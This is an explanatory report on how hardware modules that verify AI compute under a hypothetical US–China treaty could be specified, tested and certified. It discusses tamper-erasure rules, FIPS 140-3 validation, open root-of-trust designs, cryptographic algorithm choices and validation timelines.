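# Certifying independently built verification modules for an AI treaty between the United States and China

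## What is a treaty verification module, and what would it mean to certify one?

A treaty verification module is a device, separate from an AI chip, that records, checks or limits the chip's activity so that states can verify compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence. AI chips, also called accelerators, are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large models. Some proposed modules would sit beside individual chips, and others would sit on a data centre's network links. An independent body would certify a module by formally stating that its design meets a published specification. Under a treaty between the United States and China, that statement would have to convince two governments that distrust each other, and a private company in either country or a third might have built the module. No such treaty exists, and the modules are still proposals and early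 prototypes.

### Why a treaty might need devices in data centres

Suppose two states agree to cap the computing power used in any one training run, or to release powerful models only after they pass certain safety tests. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that outside observation is of limited use here and that the state under scrutiny has to cooperate. The state whose data centre is monitored is called the host state, and the state that relies on the monitoring reports is called the verifying state. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state would be both.

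*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and the second is checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Modules help with the first task and with detecting undeclared uses in known data centres. However well certified, they do not help find hidden data centres, for which states need intelligence agencies, chip registries and whistleblowers.

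Human inspectors with free access could do some of the same work, but they would also see model weights, training data and code, which a host is very unlikely to show its main rival. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal solution as a trusted third party that inspects everything and reports only whether the host complied. The paper considers such a party extremely hard to find and proposes a device instead. Certification still requires a third party, but in a smaller role, because it has to examine and vouch for only the device and never sees the host's models.

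### Two kinds of module

One kind of module is a small second processor next to the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors call it a guarantee processor and place it between the chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. From these it derives a general claim, for instance that a training run used fewer than a stated number of operations, and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a device with that private key signed the claim. Anyone who stole the private key could sign false claims, so the processor and the chip share a tamper-resistant enclosure.

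*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how such an enclosure could work. A fine conductive mesh runs through the wall, and sensors measure its resistance or capacitance. If a drill breaks the mesh, the reading changes and the device wipes its keys. A battery powers the sensors if someone cuts the outside power. Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough for verifying past activity. For a promise about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if tampered with, because the owner could otherwise break the seal openly and carry on computing.

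The other kind of module monitors the cables rather than the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's header in which the host could hide a message. It also delays packets to release them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no signal, and computes a hash of their contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the data from it.

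The host keeps the data and sends only the hashes to the verifying state. Later the verifying state picks some hashes at random, and the host must send the matching data to a separate secure facility, where rerunning the declared computation shows whether it produces the recorded outputs. If the host has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random challenges will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.1 per cent, 3,200 challenges give a probability of about 96 per cent, regardless of how much traffic the data centre handles.

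The gateway makes it hard to get the results of secret computation out of the building, but it does not prevent the computation itself. Reruns have to tolerate small numerical differences, and a host could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bit in every token (a word or piece of a word) that its models send to customers. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, Cankaya and colleagues put the worst-case leak at roughly 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect more reproducible computation to reduce the leak. For now, a gateway could meet its whole specification and still allow this leak, so certifying the gateway would not certify the treaty's verification system.

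### Why an outside company can build one

Outsiders can publish a design for a security block, as open root-of-trust projects do, but only the chip maker can put it into the layout of the die, the piece of silicon that forms the chip. Petrie and Aarne add that changes built into the silicon cannot be added to chips already in use. They estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stop mattering for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Firmware, the low-level code on the chip, is quicker to change, but chips with secure boot accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

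A discrete module avoids much of this. It can plug into a spare expansion slot or replace a part that data-centre operators already buy separately, such as the network card. Petrie and Aarne point to Amazon, which fits its own network cards to Nvidia's NVL72 racks. They also see reasons for different parties to make the guarantee processor and the enclosure.

Some modules depend more on the chip maker than others, though. A module that reads the chip's memory works only if the chip allows the reading and returns accurate data, and when Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked third-party devices from that kind of access. A gateway on an ordinary network link needs far less from the chip maker, but it can't record work that never crosses the link. It is therefore easiest for an outside company to supply the kind of module that observes the least of the chip's activity.

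### A sealed gateway, installed in both countries

For example, a company that makes no AI chips and belongs to neither the US nor the Chinese government might build a sealed gateway. It would work from an open specification, a published description of what a module must do and withstand, from which any company may build. The gateway would hash all traffic leaving a cluster (a group of linked AI chips) and sign the hashes with a private key that never leaves the box. If anyone opened the box, it would erase the key. One unit would go into a data centre in Texas and another of the same model into one in Inner Mongolia.

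This imaginary sealed gateway takes its position and its hashing from Cankaya's device, but it requires both governments to rely on one box whose inside they cannot watch. Cankaya's is a low-trust design, in which no single processor has to be trusted by both sides. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give each side a copy of the signals, so each can check the other's components. The sealed gateway is simpler to manufacture and install, but it makes the certificate far more important.

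### The chain of assurance

Turning a specification into a device that a foreign government will trust takes several separate steps. The gateway's key erasure can illustrate them.

The specification would require the module to destroy its signing key before an intruder can read it. Test requirements define how a laboratory checks this. They might specify which faces of the box to drill, at what temperatures, with the power on and with it cut, and how to confirm afterwards that no trace of the key remains in memory. Without them, two honest laboratories could run different tests and reach opposite verdicts on the same product. In conformance testing, a laboratory uses these tests to check the product against each requirement.

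An accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods and confirms that it is competent before anyone relies on it. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and, if satisfied, issues a certificate for the design. The foreign government must decide whether to accept the certificate or have the work repeated. Under mutual recognition, two states promise to accept each other's results or certificates without repeating the work. When a module arrives at a site in Texas or Inner Mongolia, someone must still check that it is the product described in the certificate.

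Accreditation concerns an organisation's competence, certification concerns a product, and recognition is another state's decision to accept a certificate, which it may make on political grounds. The United States could refuse a sound certificate based on tests by an excellent Chinese laboratory, and China could do the same to an American one. In the nuclear arms-control literature, "certification" can also mean the host's own assurance that an inspection device is safe and leaks no secrets.

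### Conformity, resistance and the unit on the floor

"Certified" can mean three different things. One is that the design conforms, which a laboratory can test by feeding the gateway known traffic, comparing the hashes with the correct values and verifying the signatures. The list of tests is finite, and a competent laboratory in either country should get the same results.

Whether the design resists attack is much harder to settle, because an attacker can try methods that are not on the list. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though an older IBM device had been broken. Yet they judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they cannot say what it would cost per device. That cost matters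 because a host has to keep every gateway in a data centre reporting, so a method that ruins nine units for each success is of little use to it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for this kind of more modest standard, which requires good evidence of tampering, comparable to what nuclear inspectors work with, rather than a box that nobody can ever open.

A design certificate covers a model of product, but a factory can build something else, so confirming that a particular unit matches the certified design requires a unit check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that outside parties test every guarantee processor and take apart a random sample of finished devices, with foreign observers present during production. Certifying the design provides none of these checks, and they need their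 own staff and money for as long as the factory runs.

### What each side fears

The verifying state fears false reports. A host that extracted the signing key could sign hashes of invented traffic. A manufacturer under pressure from the host's government could build gateways that skip certain packets, or the host could swap the certified unit for a lookalike. The host could also run an unlisted cable around the gateway. No certificate would reveal that cable, and Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical monitoring of the site to address this risk.

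The host has good reason to fear leaks, because Cankaya's device would usually sit where the data centre has already removed the outer encryption. Customers' requests and the models' answers would pass through it in readable form. In that scheme, the host receives a copy of everything sent to the verifying state and can recompute each hash. Signatures would reassure the verifying state but weaken this protection. Many signature methods mix in a fresh random number, and a dishonest gateway could choose those numbers to carry hidden bits to the other side. The host could confirm that every signature was valid and still not notice the leak. A specification for the sealed gateway would have to address this risk.

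The host also fears remote shutdown. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in a module's licensing mechanism to restrict the other bloc's chips. The sealed gateway has no licence to withdraw, but all the cluster's outgoing traffic runs through it, so a secret command to stop forwarding would also cut customers off. A false tamper alarm would do less obvious damage. The key would disappear and the signed reports would stop, making an innocent host appear to be cheating. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An evaluator could test for that separation.

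Since the treaty is reciprocal, the United States and China would each have both sets of fears about the same module design. If only one country knew of a weakness, it could exploit it to forge reports at home and read the other's traffic abroad.

### What exists today

The United States and China are not close to negotiating any of this. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and the two sides were planning talks on sharing ways to test advanced systems, according to VOA's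 *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month, at Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how that would work in practice. These reports mention no inspection arrangements or devices.

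The hardware is not ready either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four include off-chip verification, none of which has been built. Ansari writes that the mechanisms such proposals depend on "do not yet exist at governance grade". Cankaya's group has run a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link runs at 100 gigabits a second. The group says the design still needs empirical validation, and expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

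None of these technical works identifies a published standard for treaty modules or a body that certifies them. Petrie and Aarne come closest, remarking that a process similar to FIPS 140-3, the current version of the American standard, could be used for the guarantee processor.

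## What would an open specification have to contain before anyone could certify against it?

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for a guarantee processor and its enclosure, probably the nearest thing in the technical proposals to a specification. The goals include accurate timekeeping, resistance to invasive attacks and infrequent false alarms. For cost, they offer a rough guess of an extra 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations demand it, and 20 per cent with high-level backing. But the list has no figure for how accurate the clock must be or how rare the false alarms, so a laboratory could not test these goals as they stand. Engineers can settle such figures as they build, but the specification would have to state them before certification, because a laboratory that chose them would be writing the specification itself.

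A specification must set out what every module has to do, so publishing a finished design for one module is not enough. A laboratory that has only the design can check whether a new module is a faithful copy, but it has no basis for judging a rival module that does the same job differently, or for deciding whether the original was secure enough.

### The parts of a specification

For the sealed gateway, a specification would need at least the parts below. The requirements and figures are invented for illustration.

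| Part | Sample requirement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Hash every outgoing packet | After 24 hours at 100 gigabits a second, every hash matches the laboratory's own |
| Interfaces | Exchange data only through the listed ports | No other connector or debugging pin responds to any listed probe |
| Message formats | Send reports in one fixed layout with no optional fields | Two programs, which each side wrote from the text alone, decode 10,000 reports identically |
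| Physical protection | Detect any hole wider than 0.5 mm | Every test hole triggers the tamper response |
| Key handling | Create the signing key inside the box and never export it | Code review and port monitoring find no route out for the key |
| Update rules | Install firmware only if both states have signed it, and never an older version | The gateway rejects a file with one signature, and an old file with two |

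The specification also needs an attacker model that defines the skills, equipment, time and number of practice units the laboratory should assume an attacker has. Without one, a laboratory that attacked the module for a week and one that attacked it for six months could both claim to have tested its resistance. For a treaty module, the attacker is a state that has the device in its own building for years, and no laboratory can match that. The specification therefore has to limit how much effort the laboratory puts into its attack, and both governments have to accept the risk that an attack exceeding that limit would succeed.

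### One requirement in full

Suppose the specification contained only this sentence: "The gateway must immediately erase its signing key on intrusion." Existing standards use similar language. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that a FIPS 140-3 level 3 module should immediately erase its unprotected secrets when it detects tampering at a removable cover or door. Level 4 extends the detection to the entire enclosure.

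If a specification says only that a gateway must erase its key immediately upon intrusion, two laboratories could follow it and reach opposite results. One might open the lid of a running gateway at room temperature, request a signature, get an error and pass the product. Another might cut the outside power, cool the gateway to −40 °C, because some memory chips hold their contents longer when cold, and drill through a side wall. It would fail the product if it found part of the key still in memory. The specification therefore has to define what counts as an intrusion, how quickly the key must be erased and how much of it may survive.

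The specification would have to define even basic terms such as "erase". *Tidying Up*, by ZeroRISC, a company that develops open security chips, describes erasing secrets from permanent memory made of tiny fuses. FIPS 140-3 requires the device to overwrite the secrets, treat them as inaccessible, erase any checksums of them and signal that it has finished. Because a few fuses may never blow, ZeroRISC's design treats erasure as complete once a set share of the fuses in a marker has blown, for example more than 90 per cent. The company that builds the chip chooses the share, so two suppliers could start from the same open design, choose different thresholds and both report a successful erasure.

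Blowing fuses also takes a lot of charge and has to proceed one word of memory at a time. That suits the planned retirement of a device better than a race against a drill, so the gateway would more sensibly hold its key in battery-powered memory. A measurable rule for it might read:

> When a hole wider than 0.5 mm opens in any face of the enclosure, the gateway must overwrite with zeros every copy of the signing key, every value from which anyone could compute the key, and every checksum of these. It must finish within 10 milliseconds, at any temperature from −60 °C to 85 °C, with outside power on or off. It must then refuse to sign and display a permanent tamper signal.

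The test procedure could run as follows:

1. The supplier delivers 36 gateways from normal production. They run test firmware that loads a key known to the laboratory, since the normal firmware never reveals one.
2. The laboratory drills one gateway for each combination of six faces, three temperatures and power on or off. It picks the exact spot at random, so that the supplier cannot reinforce it in advance.
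3. Instruments record when the hole reaches 0.5 mm and when the overwriting ends.
4. The laboratory reads the memory at the test temperature, looks for any trace of the known key, and confirms that the gateway refuses to sign and shows the tamper signal.

The supplier would also submit evidence, including drawings of the enclosure and its mesh, a list of every place in memory that ever holds the key, the source code for the erasure, and calculations showing that the battery can power the erasure at −60 °C. FIPS 140-3 already pairs requirements with supplier evidence and laboratory tests. In the Common Criteria system, *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024) similarly sets mandatory checks for one class of security component.

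The gateway design passes only if all 36 units finish in time, keep no trace of the key, refuse to sign and show the signal. If an instrument breaks, the laboratory repeats that trial on a fresh unit. Two competent laboratories should now agree about a clearly good or clearly bad product, but they could still disagree about a borderline one because the holes are placed randomly.

The number of units tested matters as much as the drilling. If *n* trials produce no failures, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), assuming that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. For 36 trials, that limit is about 8 per cent. Lowering it to below 1 per cent takes 299 trials, each of which destroys a gateway. A host that succeeded once in twelve attempts would set off about eleven tamper signals, so whether 8 per cent is good enough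 depends on the treaty.

The host needs a matching limit on false alarms. Suppose the specification allowed one accidental erasure per 1,000 gateway-years. Showing this by direct testing, at the same level of confidence, would take about 3,000 gateway-years without one, for example 3,000 gateways running for a year. No supplier is likely to do that before its first sale. The specification would therefore have to accept harsher, shorter tests plus an analysis of the design, and include criteria for the laboratory to judge both.

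### What OpenTitan and Caliptra leave to the builder

OpenTitan and Caliptra are the obvious starting points for an open module. Both are open designs for a root of trust, the part of a device that checks its other code and protects the secrets used in those checks. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that Chromebooks with OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton had gone on sale. Google expected to put the chips into its own data centres later that year. OpenTitan's design and documentation are public, more than 40,000 tests run on the design every night, and anyone may manufacture it.

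Such tests check the design's logic, but a manufactured chip can still leak secrets through its power use or misbehave when someone disturbs its voltage. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the German institute worked with the design teams to examine OpenTitan silicon under a strong attack model. The work led to several hardening measures, which suggests that neither openness nor nightly testing had been enough.

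OpenTitan also has a form of certification, but outsiders cannot yet prepare for it. Its trademark policy lets anyone build the design, but only an approved chip may carry the name. To be approved, a chip must meet a technical framework and have the consent of the board of lowRISC, the non-profit that owns the trademark. For now, the project agrees the conditions case by case with its members and promises general guidance as more chips appear. A treaty could not work that way, because a Chinese supplier would need to know the pass criteria before asking anyone in Britain or America for approval.

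Caliptra is a block that chip designers build into a larger data-centre chip. CHIPS Alliance publishes *Caliptra*'s specification, circuit code and firmware, and expects companies to adopt the code unchanged. The specification explicitly excludes physical countermeasures, analogue circuits, testing after manufacture, and certification. Its threat model covers an attacker who probes the chip's pins or heats or freezes the chip, but not one who removes the package lid. It strongly recommends protection against induced faults and power analysis but does not require it. The company that builds the box must therefore meet most of the gateway's key-erasure rule itself, even if it copies Caliptra perfectly.

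Caliptra and OpenTitan both offer useful models for update rules, though they designed them for commercial owners. Caliptra firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner, and a treaty version could assign those two roles to the two states. Google presents OpenTitan's ownership transfer as a way for owners to avoid co-signing and control their own update schedule. In a treaty module, ownership transfer would let the host change the firmware without the verifying state's consent.

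Caliptra also lets an owner burn fresh random data into a new chip, which gives it an identity that a thief with a copy of the factory secret cannot imitate. The chip has only two slots for this data. A treaty specification would have to settle whether the host, the verifying state or both fill them, and who watches the process.

In October 2025, CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 of Caliptra's circuit code, with new post-quantum algorithms (designed to withstand quantum computers) and protection against side-channel leaks. It also finalised the accompanying integration document, which includes guidelines for testing the block inside a larger chip. Caliptra and related projects remain active, and by August 2026 CHIPS Alliance (2026) was advertising sessions on them at that October's Open Compute Project summit. Their published tests cover the block and its integration, but a treaty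 needs tests for the finished module.

### Reviews without a pass mark

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, runs a review scheme called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) that examines finished products more deeply. Data-centre companies used to commission their own security audits of suppliers, and Microsoft says the results usually stayed with the company that received them. Microsoft and Google created SAFE with the project so that many buyers could use one approved reviewer's work.

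*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the reviewer's side. The supplier gives the reviewer design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its experts, and the reviewer checks the existing threat model or writes one. The review can then cover up to three scopes. In scope 1, the reviewer looks for ways to compromise a component. Scope 2 adds the interactions between components, and scope 3 adds physical resilience. In one scope 3 review, the team injected faults into a device's main chip and quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass its firmware checks.

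Under SAFE, the supplier receives a detailed report, chooses which problems to fix and can ask for a retest. There is no pass or fail result. To claim endorsement, the supplier must publish a short report, but that report may list unresolved problems. Because the supplier decides whether to publish anything, a verifying state could not tell an unreviewed product from one that had done badly. New firmware releases need a further review of the changes, and a treaty scheme would benefit from the same requirement.

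In January 2026 the project added SOLID, a set of minimum requirements for data-centre devices. According to *Open Compute Project* by Tetrel, an approved review company, suppliers declare their own compliance and SAFE reviewers check the declarations. Some requirements are easy to test. For example, a device must refuse to return to older firmware, and a reviewer can check this by trying to install an older version. Others are much less specific, such as the requirement that a root of trust include protections against fault injection.

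*How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting the test company Keysight's review service, quotes the aim of OCP S.O.L.I.D. as requirements that are "practical and understandable, rather than definite specifications". If a device doesn't meet a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. An experienced buyer can use that judgement, but two rival governments could argue about it for years.

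### Two sets of algorithms

The specification must also name the algorithms the gateway uses to hash traffic and sign reports. US validation accepts only algorithms approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chinese certification tests China's national set, the SM algorithms, which include SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. A gateway would need both sets to pass in both countries.

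Existing designs already follow the American rule. Caliptra's threat model treats every algorithm that NIST has not approved as providing no security, including ChaCha20, a cipher widely used on the internet. It would treat the SM algorithms the same way, however strong they are. China also has reason to distrust American cryptography. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

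There seems to be no published estimate of what reconciling the two sets would cost, but the gateway's workload shows where the costs would fall. One option is to support both sets and let a setting choose between them. This keeps a single hardware model, but both laboratories have to study all the code, since a flaw in one mode could expose the other's keys. An attacker who can change the setting can also pick the algorithm he knows how to break. It is also unclear which setting the gateway in Inner Mongolia should use, since China might require SM algorithms in its own data centre, while the United States, which has to rely on the reports, would want NIST's.

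The gateway could instead run both sets at once, attaching two hashes and two signatures to each record. The verifying state would accept a record only if all four checked out. A forger would then have to break both signature methods, and a host substituting false data would have to match both hashes. Caliptra already puts two signatures on its identity certificates, one conventional and one post-quantum, though NIST has approved both methods.

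Using two hashes protects secrecy only as well as the weaker one does, because the verifying state receives both and can study whichever leaks more. A second signature also adds random numbers in which a dishonest gateway could hide data. Signing records in batches needs little hardware, so most of the extra hardware would be for a second hashing engine that can keep up with a 100-gigabit link. Each country's certification scheme would also have to allow the product to contain algorithms that don't count toward certification under its own rules.

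Issuing two variants of the gateway, one with NIST algorithms and one with SM algorithms, would fit the existing schemes most easily, because each could be certified in its own country. But suppliers would have to maintain both versions and test each one after every change. More seriously, neither certificate would help the other state trust the reports. Two variants would also split the stock of devices, which weakens a safeguard that Aarne and Petrie suggest. They would assign finished units to customers at random so that nobody can steer a compromised batch to a chosen site, and this works less well if one country can use only half the units. For a reciprocal treaty, it seems worth adding a second hashing engine so that every gateway can run both sets of algorithms at once.

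### Who writes the text, and who may change it

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology. For the permanent standard, the body could adapt an existing design, create a new one jointly, or combine parts from each bloc. Each option gives different people control of the specification.

Adapting an existing design is likely to be quickest, but someone already controls its specification. Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, but four American companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). A treaty body could hardly let Nvidia help rewrite the specification for a device that monitors Nvidia's chips. It would probably freeze one version, have both states examine it, and decide for itself which later changes to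 adopt. Aarne and Petrie think a detailed international review, with a justification for every design choice, could settle most fears of subtle backdoors, though they think a sufficiently suspicious state might still demand a new design.

With a joint design, the two states would write the specification together and could challenge each choice before it became fixed. Aarne and Petrie think the case for this is strongest for the secure enclosure, because engineers cannot formally prove that a physical barrier works, as they can with some software and chip logic. Joint authorship would probably also give each state a veto over amendments. If researchers found a way through the enclosure's mesh, a government that was secretly using the same method could delay the repair.

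Combining parts from both blocs requires less agreement about how each part works inside. In Aarne and Petrie's design, data pass through two processors, one from each bloc, that follow the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A shared enclosure, or several nested ones from different blocs, protects the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest the idea could still work if, for example, overhead rose from 5 to 10 per cent.

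Each bloc could revise its own processor's internals and test them under its own scheme. But the shared part of the specification would have to define the processors' output to the last bit. If the two design teams interpreted an ambiguous sentence differently, the outputs would not match, even if neither processor had been tampered with, and the mismatch would lock the gateway and cut off the data centre's customers. The outputs would also have to be compared before they were signed, because the two processors would hold different keys and so produce different signatures. Each processor could then sign with its own country's algorithms.

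Aarne and Petrie would mix the approaches, adapting existing firmware and chip logic while designing the enclosure jointly. Whichever mixture the states chose, they would have to control the tests as tightly as the requirements. NIST notes that under FIPS 140-3, the validation authority may change, add or delete the tests and the evidence that suppliers must submit. A treaty party with that power could drop the cold-temperature trials without changing the key-erasure rule, then certify gateways that an attacker could defeat with a freezer and a drill.

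## How does FIPS 140-3 validate a security module, and what would that tell a treaty party?

Unlike SAFE reviews, FIPS 140-3 has a pass mark. An accredited laboratory tests a cryptographic module against every requirement that applies to it. The module is the hardware, firmware or software that holds keys and uses them to encrypt, hash or sign data. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from the testing company Lightship Security, warns suppliers that they get no credit for partial compliance. A certificate for the sealed gateway would give a treaty party good evidence about how the box protects its signing key, but almost none about whether the reports signed with that key are true.

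The United States and Canada have run the scheme together since 1995. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have validated more than 5,000 modules. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography, and NIST treats data secured with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected.

### International standards with American annexes

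FIPS 140-3 leaves most of its technical content to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) explains how they fit together. ISO/IEC 24759 quotes each requirement word for word, followed by the evidence the supplier must provide and the instructions for the tester.

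NIST changes parts of both standards through its own publications. An earlier edition of the manual, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), lists four ISO annexes that NIST replaces. They cover approved algorithms, key generation and exchange methods, and authentication methods, along with tests of defences against non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key from the device's power use. The ISO text allows a validation authority to make such substitutions, so two countries can adopt the same standard and still approve different cryptography.

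### What the four levels demand

FIPS 140-3 has requirements in 11 areas, including interfaces, firmware, physical security, key management and self-tests. Modules can reach one of four levels, and the physical requirements for hardware are much stricter at higher levels.

| Level | Physical protection | Effect on someone attacking the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with ordinary protective coatings | Nothing beyond a normal case stands in the way |
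| 2 | An opaque covering, with seals, coatings or locks that show tampering | An inspector can find the damage later |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, erasure of unprotected secrets when a removable cover or door opens, and protection against or testing under abnormal temperature and voltage | Opening the lid erases the key, but drilling through a wall need not |
| 4 | A detection envelope around the whole module, automatic shutdown or erasure at abnormal temperature or voltage, and defences against induced faults | Drilling through any face should erase the key |

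The gateway's key-erasure rule covers all six faces of the box, and only level 4 of FIPS 140-3 comes close to matching it. The treaty would still have to add its own figures, such as the 10-millisecond limit and the 36 drilling trials.

A module's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any applicable area, so a buyer who reads only that number can miss a higher level in one of them. Apple's Secure Key Store, for instance, is labeled "SL2/PHY3" on NIST's list of pending modules, meaning level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security. A treaty specification should therefore set the physical level separately.

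### From the laboratory to the certificate

NVLAP, NIST's laboratory accreditation programme, must accredit a laboratory before it can test modules. Testers take an examination, assessors visit the site, and the validation programme may give the applicant a sample product to test and judge its competence from the report. An accredited laboratory must keep at least two certified testers and, after its first year, submit at least two reports a year. It also receives penalty points for bad work. A security flaw in a module that it passed, or a deliberately misleading report, can add five points, and the validation programme recommends suspension if a laboratory reaches 12 points within two years.

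The gateway's supplier would hire one of these laboratories, of which Lawlor counted 23 worldwide. The supplier could send the gateway to the laboratory or set it up for testing on its own premises. In a separate algorithm test, the gateway hashes and signs prescribed inputs, and the tester compares its outputs with known answers. Another check covers the entropy source, which supplies unpredictable bits for making keys. The laboratory then runs the ISO/IEC 24759 tests. If the gateway fails one, the supplier corrects the fault and resubmits the gateway.

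Once everything passes, the laboratory sends its report to the validation programme with a signed recommendation. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, NIST then collects its fee, reviewers look quickly for obvious problems, and the report waits for a full review. The reviewers then send comments, which the laboratory may have to answer with more documents or testing. After a final check, the programme issues the certificate, which normally stays active for five years.

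The government reviewers never test the gateway themselves during this procedure. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, describes the programme as validating "third-party assertions" that modules meet the standard. A foreign government that accepted the certificate would be relying on a laboratory that the supplier hired and on two other governments' reading of the laboratory's report.

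### What the gateway's certificate would cover

The standard covers key storage, self-tests and tamper response. The laboratory would trace where the signing key exists inside the module and how the module erases it. It would check that the gateway tests its firmware and algorithms and stops working if a test fails. It would compare the ports with the supplier's documents and attack the enclosure as the chosen security level requires.

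Algorithm testing can show that the gateway computes the right hash for a given block of data, but it can't show that every packet on the cable reaches the hashing engine. A gateway that skipped one packet in a thousand, or every packet going to one address, could still pass the algorithm tests, since each hash it did produce would be correct. FIPS 140-3 doesn't require complete capture or accurate traffic counts, nor does it require the header overwriting and fixed release schedule that Cankaya's gateway uses to block hidden messages.

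The supplier also chooses how much of the device to certify by drawing a cryptographic boundary, and the standard applies only inside it. Lawlor recommends the smallest usable boundary because a larger one earns no extra credit. That is sensible for a company selling to federal agencies, but a gateway supplier who followed the advice might certify only the chip that holds the signing key and leave out the circuits that copy packets off the cable. The chip would sign whatever those circuits sent it, and its tamper sensors would not detect a new wire soldered between the chip and the circuits. The treaty specification would have to draw the boundary around the whole gateway.

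Products with similar functions are already in the programme. On 28 November 2026, NIST listed 226 modules under laboratory test, including a packet-capture appliance from cPacket Networks and a networking module for Amazon's Nitro system. A certificate for the cPacket appliance would cover its cryptography, but a separate test would be needed to show whether it captures every packet.

### How long validation takes

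In October 2025 Lawlor estimated that a typical level 1 validation took about a year, including two to four months of testing. On 24 September, 236 modules had left the laboratory and were in the government's part of the process. About 15 people ran the programme, which issued seven validations in August and September. According to Lawlor, the programme aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026, partly by giving some simpler modules a narrower review.

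The histories of two modules show how the time was spent. The website sec-certs saves copies of NIST's list on most days and uses them to build a history of each module. sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* covers part of an Intel network controller, and sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE* covers a security engine on one of Amazon's server cards. Both modules are data-centre hardware, so they resemble the gateway more than most products on the list do.

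| Stage | Intel, days | Amazon, days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review to start | 250 | 329 |
| Under review | 50 | 25 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 40 | 9 |
| Reviewers considering the answers | 1 | 14 |
| Total before finalization | 341 | 377 |

Intel's module was waiting for 73 per cent of its time in the process, and Amazon's for 87 per cent. Intel's reached finalization, the last stage, on 14 May 2026, and Amazon's on 5 June. Such delays were common, and CyberScoop reported that NIST's last 30 validations had taken 348 days on average. But David Hawes, who manages the programme, told CyberScoop that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months.

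On 24 November 2026, NIST had 182 modules in process, 23 per cent fewer than in September 2025. This total overstates the queue, because a module stays on the list throughout its review. Of the 174 entries that NIST displayed, only 12 were waiting for a review to start. Eight of those had reached that stage in the previous four weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025.

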